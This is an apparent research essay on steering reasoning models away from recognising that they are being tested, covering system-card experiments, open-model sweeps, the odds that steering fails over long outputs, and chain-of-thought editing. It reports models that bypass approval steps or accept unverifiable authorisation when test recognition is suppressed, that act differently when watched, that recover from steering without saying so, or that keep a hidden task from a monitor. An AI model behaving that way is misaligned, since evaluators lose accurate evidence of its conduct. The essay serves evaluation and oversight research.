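Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes a similar experiment with better controls. The researchers compared three vectors related to testing with five control vectors made from pairs of sentences that have nothing to do with testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. They steered Mythos 5 at every layer, using vectors about a hundredth as long as a typical activation, and found almost no loss of quality. An unusually large share of the 200 audit scenarios were ones in which the model tends to mention being tested.

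Of the three steering vectors, only one clearly made the model both mention testing less and misbehave more. It came from descriptions of agents that act differently when watched. A vector for being monitored increased misaligned behaviour but did not clearly reduce mentions of testing. The third, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, had no clear effect on either.

Some of the meaningless vectors increased misaligned behaviour by about as much as the successful one, so part of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any direction. The effect on mentions of testing is more convincing, because the meaningless vectors did not consistently raise or lower them.

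The successful vector most affected two behaviours, accepting authorisation claims that the model couldn't verify and bypassing approval steps. Help with weapons of mass destruction stayed close to zero under every vector. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often identified a relevant concern in its reasoning, but then went ahead regardless or left the concern out of its final output. Anthropic interprets this to mean that recognising a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to help it notice one.

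This makes recoveries harder to count. The steered behaviour continued even after the model wrote down a concern that looked like the start of a self-correction. Counting written doubts as resistance would therefore have included cases where the steering had its full effect.

Anthropic also steered another version of Mythos 5 away from the idea that its work would be graded, on coding tasks from training. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or announce that it had followed instructions. Graders seem to reward all three, and the model's reward for behaviour also fell. The researchers noticed little change in the content of the solutions, but did not measure other effects systematically. Steering can apparently change how a model presents its work while leaving most of the work intact, although these tasks don't show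 how long the change lasts.

### Recognising a test can work in either direction

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), later published as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, describes steering open reasoning models towards and away from recognising that they are being tested. The steering had a significant effect on safety, but the effect differed between models. A model does not always behave better when it recognises a test, and it may comply with a harmful request *more* readily if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

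Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes using a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into written descriptions, on transcripts that monitoring had flagged. In some of them, the model apparently believed it was in a fake environment testing whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. The white-box analysis for this model relied on these descriptions and did not include a suppression experiment.

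In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, but that test recognition has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Steering against test recognition removes one influence, which may have been making the model look better or worse, but it doesn't necessarily make the model act as it would in real use.

### Open models at higher strengths

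Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) ran a larger sweep on open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluation, and computed a direction from the average difference in activations. They used it to steer two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models on 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. A separate judge model scored how clearly each response showed awareness of being tested, from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model changed its strategy because of the test).

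Steering towards the idea of a test raised the average score by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo reasoning model and 0.2 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often returned nothing. The strongest vectors had the same length as an average activation. Relative to activation size, they were roughly a hundred times larger than those Anthropic used on Mythos 5, although Heidari and colleagues added theirs at only one layer.

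Steering the opposite way, which is what a safety tester would want, had little visible effect because at least 93.9% of each model's responses already scored 0 without steering. The experiment therefore shows that steering along this direction can make models talk about tests, but not that it can keep them from recognising one.

Heidari and colleagues also capped the steered outputs at 2,048 tokens. The open models in *OEIS-Equiv* wrote a median of at least 60,800 tokens on hard proofs, about 30 times that cap. A reasoning model may still be working on its answer at token 2,048, so the cap excludes most of the output in which it could recover late.

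### Steering in a released model

Anthropic planned a different use of steering in Claude Fable 5, as part of a safeguard against helping other companies build frontier language models. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted, said the safeguard would make the model less effective at such work through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors or small additions to the weights.

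Unlike the model's other restrictions, this one would be invisible to the user. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask, and the company decided to make the restriction visible. The revised safeguard passes these requests to a less capable model.

Recovery would have meant something different here, because lowering a model's ability to write working code leaves mistakes in the text, which suppressing test recognition doesn't necessarily do. Reasoning models check their results, and failed tests and error messages reveal that something is wrong. A model might therefore repair the damage over a long task, or waste a lot of text trying.

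Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 offers a hint of the second outcome. The company reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model, and that the launched version did not increase those signs. But it does not say which method caused the failures, so they may have been unrelated to steering.

### Does recovery undermine these controls?

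Llama-3.3-70B sometimes returned to the question it was asked while steering pushed it towards an unrelated topic. This becomes a safety problem if models also resist steering on safety-relevant matters, if the resistance grows as they write more, and if nobody notices when the resistance succeeds. A steering control could then pass a short test but fail during a long task. The evidence is stronger for some of these assumptions than for others.

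The argument is weakest where it extends results on irrelevant topics to safety. A paragraph about body positions is obviously out of place in an answer about probability, and the unsteered model sometimes restarted after reading such text. A model that treats an invented scenario as real may write nothing that looks out of place, so it would lack the usual trigger for a restart.

The scenario itself could also lead the model to recognize the test again. Anthropic had a model rate how suspicious its audit scenarios were, and every measure of test recognition in Mythos 5 was higher in the more suspicious ones. One of the most suspicious asked a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. Clues like this stay in the context for the whole chain of thought, so the model can conclude again at any point that it is being tested, much as a deleted sentence can come back when the text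 that led to it is still there. A suppression vector has to outweigh the clues each time the model reads them.

Sonnet 4.5 may have become harder to steer during training. In an earlier version, almost every vector eliminated mentions of testing, and misaligned actions rose further than in the final version. Anthropic attributes part of the difference to improvements in the final model's behaviour that were unrelated to test recognition. The final model also mentioned testing more often before steering, so there was more to suppress.

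If a model has some fixed chance of recovering from steering at each token, a longer output is more likely to contain at least one recovery. It would be a more serious problem if the model became harder to steer as it wrote, but the available experiments weakly suggest the opposite. Steering against doubt showed no sign of wearing off in Qwen3-1.7B. In the refusal experiment, the reasoning that the model wrote under steering made it comply more, so text written under steering can reinforce the steering. Both results come from small models, and neither involves a long task with repeated evidence that the steered conclusion is wrong.

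The assumption that recovery could go unnoticed has the most support. For individual prompts, Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship between how test-like a prompt looked in the model's activations and whether the response mentioned a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and was mostly no better than for random directions. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* argues that if models recognize a test and act on that without saying so, anyone who monitors only the output will miss it. Anthropic measured test recognition in Mythos 5 with probes on its activations, written descriptions of those activations and direct questions to the model, and the results agreed only weakly.

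A silent recovery would be especially misleading in a safety test. Suppose steering keeps a model from recognizing a test for the first thousand tokens, but the model then works out that it is being tested, doesn't mention it, and behaves well. Not realizing that the steering had failed, the testers would conclude that the model behaves well even when it thinks the situation is real.

Only 3.8% of Llama-3.3-70B's steered responses contained an open, successful restart, which is reassuring. But this figure doesn't measure how often a model recovers silently, which is the case that matters most here.

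An experimenter can steer at every token, so a model that recovers at one token is steered again at the next. Steering can also be applied at every layer, as in the Mythos 5 experiment, which may leave later layers less opportunity to cancel it. But each additional intervention also disturbs the model, and the weaker steering that Sonnet 4.5 needed in longer audits shows that constant steering can do damage. A developer could instead steer only when a classifier detects the unwanted state. That would do less damage, provided that the classifier still recognised the state after the model had adapted to being steered.

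### Protection against hostile steering

Anyone who runs an open model can steer it towards complying with harmful requests. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance could protect against this but could equally interfere with steering meant to make a model safer, since the model cannot distinguish between the two. They also suggest that prompts could reduce restarts when a developer wants the steering to keep working, just as a prompt to self-monitor increased them.

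This choice of settings probably helps an attacker more than a developer. An attacker with the weights can try other vectors and strengths, edit the prompt, or retrain the model, and may need to succeed only once. If a model resisted hostile steering in 90% of independent attempts, ten attempts would still give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. A developer who relies on steering for safety usually needs it to work nearly every time, so even a rate of resistance that wouldn't stop an attacker can make steering too unreliable as a safety control.

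### From 500 tokens to 20,000

A simple calculation shows why a short test says little about a long task. Suppose a control has a 1% chance of failing in each block of 500 tokens, and the blocks are independent. The chance that it gets through n tokens without failing is

survival = 0.99^(n/500)

If steering has a 99% chance of surviving each 500-token stretch, independently of the others, its chance of surviving 20,000 tokens is 0.99^40, or about 67%. At 60,800 tokens, the chance falls to about 29%. A test that stopped after 500 tokens would give a survival rate of 99%.

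Independence is a convenient assumption, not a realistic one. The table shows how the result at 20,000 tokens changes with other made-up assumptions.

| Chance of failure in each block of 500 tokens | No failure in 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Always 1% | 67% |
| Starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth with each block | 91% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each block | 30% |
| Always 4% | 20% |
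| Always 10% on one task in ten, zero on the rest | 90% |

The second row represents reinforcement, where each block of text written under steering makes the next block more likely to follow the steering. The total risk then levels off, and about 90% of runs would never fail, no matter how long they ran. In the third row, the model gathers evidence against the steered conclusion as it reasons, so the control weakens.

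The fourth row represents more frequent attempts at recovery. The control's original 1% chance of failure per block could arise if the model attempted to recover in 2% of blocks and succeeded half the time. If attempts became four times as common and succeeded at the same rate, the chance of failure would rise to 4% per block. This is plausible because a single sentence asking Llama-3.3-70B to monitor itself had roughly that effect on its restarts.

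In the last row, the average risk in the first block is again 1%, but all of it comes from a few tasks on which the control is almost certain to fail eventually. A short test can't distinguish this from the first row. The difference matters because a developer could try to identify the vulnerable tasks and handle them separately, but not if every task carried the same risk.

All five rows are calculated as if the first failure were permanent, but if steering continues, the control could start working again. If it had a 1% chance of failing in each block while working, and a 19% chance of recovering in each block after a failure, it would be working in about 95% of runs at any moment late in a long output. A third of the runs would still have had at least one failure by 20,000 tokens. The 95% figure is probably the relevant one for a control on writing style, but a single failure may be enough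 for a model to delete evidence that the control was meant to protect.

It is tempting to replace the made-up 1% with the 3.8% from Llama-3.3-70B, which would give a survival rate of about 21%. This would be a mistake for several reasons:

- The 3.8% is a rate per response, not per 500 tokens, and it comes from ordinary answers to everyday questions rather than long reasoning.
- McKenzie and colleagues chose irrelevant topics and tuned the strength so that first attempts scored badly. A safety control would use a different direction at a strength that leaves the output usable.
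- A response counted if its last attempt scored higher than its first by any amount, so many of these recoveries were partial. A slightly better answer doesn't mean that the steering had stopped working.
- The figure leaves out silent recovery.
- The researchers applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already written. This prevents strong steering from producing loops, but it may also help a model leave the steered topic.

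The errors don't all go in the same direction, so the 3.8% is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the chance that a safety control fails.

### What a sound test needs

A sound test has to measure the effect of steering at different positions in the same long tasks. Scoring only the final answer would miss a lapse that the model later reversed. Averaging over whatever text exists at each position would also mislead, because only the longest outputs reach the late positions, and these probably come from harder tasks. One design that avoids both problems is to branch from saved points:

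1. Run the model on long tasks with steering and without it, and save each chain of thought at, say, 500, 5,000 and 20,000 tokens.
2. From each saved point, sample many continuations with the steering on and many with it off.
3. For the continuations with steering off, use the original cached states in half of them and recompute the states from the text in the other half.
4. Repeat everything with several control vectors of the same length, at the same layers.
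5. Score what the model does next, and not only what it writes about its reasons.

If steered continuations of steered text drift back towards normal behaviour at later points, the model is counteracting the steering, whereas if they move further away, the text is reinforcing it. Comparing continuations with the steering on and off shows how much of the effect comes from the earlier text alone, and comparing the two kinds of cached states shows whether anything besides the words contributes.

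The controls should include both random directions and vectors made from meaningless sentence pairs. Random directions test whether any push of that size changes the behaviour, but a model may barely respond to a direction that its layers don't use. Vectors from sentence pairs are more like the ones developers use. The Mythos 5 experiment shows the value of using several controls, since a single control might have been one of those with little effect.

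Silent recovery is harder to count. The most direct evidence is the model's behaviour, such as whether it refused, asked for approval or deleted the file. If the behaviour is ambiguous, researchers can check whether the suppressed representation has returned in the activations. They should use a different measure from the one that produced the steering vector, because subtracting a vector lowers the reading on that direction even if the model represents the concept in another way. People should also check a sample of the judge's scores, since the judge that McKenzie and colleagues tried for silent recovery was unreliable.

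The tasks should require long reasoning, such as writing a large program or a difficult proof, rather than be short questions with a demand for more words. Researchers should report how much steering lowers ordinary performance at each length and how many outputs they excluded as garbled. Anthropic's researchers chose steering strengths by hand for Sonnet 4.5 and call for more systematic methods.

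If a steering control never fails in 100 long runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. At 20,000 tokens each, those runs total 6 million tokens for one vector at one strength, not counting comparison runs. The expense may be one reason published tests are short, but a developer that relies on steering in a product could afford it.

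### Editing the reasoning text instead

A developer can also control a reasoning model by editing its chain of thought. The simplest method is to insert a fixed sentence, such as a reminder to consider the ethics of an action, at random points. Another is to find a phrase that signals trouble, delete it, and either replace it or have the model rewrite that part.

Text editing has practical advantages over steering. Anyone can read an edit and judge whether it makes sense, whereas a steering vector may carry unintended meanings. For example, Anthropic found that its vector contrasting a test with an ordinary conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. An edit also doesn't push activations into unusual states, and it stays in the context, so no one has to reapply it.

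However, the model may not follow an edit. Most of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested recovered from inserted errors, and in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues, handwritten sentences had much less effect than sentences the model might have written. A developer can therefore easily apply an edit written in advance, but it may have little effect. Rewriting the model's own text has more effect but limits the developer to things the model was reasonably likely to say.

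Another weakness is that the control can miss the moment to intervene. A filter that looks for "this is a test" will miss "the setup seems artificial", as well as any recognition the model doesn't write down. In some Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the model argued at length about whether to take a harmful action, although its activations suggested that it had already decided to. Editing the argument in those cases might change the explanation but not the action. Anthropic also found that when the same model was prompted to complete a hidden task without alerting a monitor, it wrote very little reasoning even at its maximum effort setting, so there would have been little to edit.

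The main advantage of steering is that it can affect computation the model never writes down. In the refusal experiment, steering combined with reasoning rewritten under steering overcame more refusals than either did alone. That experiment made a model less safe, but the same combination might also be used to make a model safer. A developer could steer the model and insert reminders that support the steering, so that if one failed, the other would still be in place. The two safeguards would not be independent, though, because a model that found strong evidence against the steered conclusion could have reason to reject both.

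Changing the original task may be easier than either method when the only aim is an honest test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' recognition of tests depended on how plausible the task was, and that even capable models stopped recognizing tests when the researchers removed instructions to reflect on their own thinking. Anthropic likewise found the least recognition in audits built from real coding sessions. A more plausible test leaves fewer clues for the model to find later in its reasoning, so there is less for steering to suppress. However, some dangerous situations, such as a request for weapons-grade nuclear material, are inherently implausible, and adding realistic detail won't make them look ordinary.
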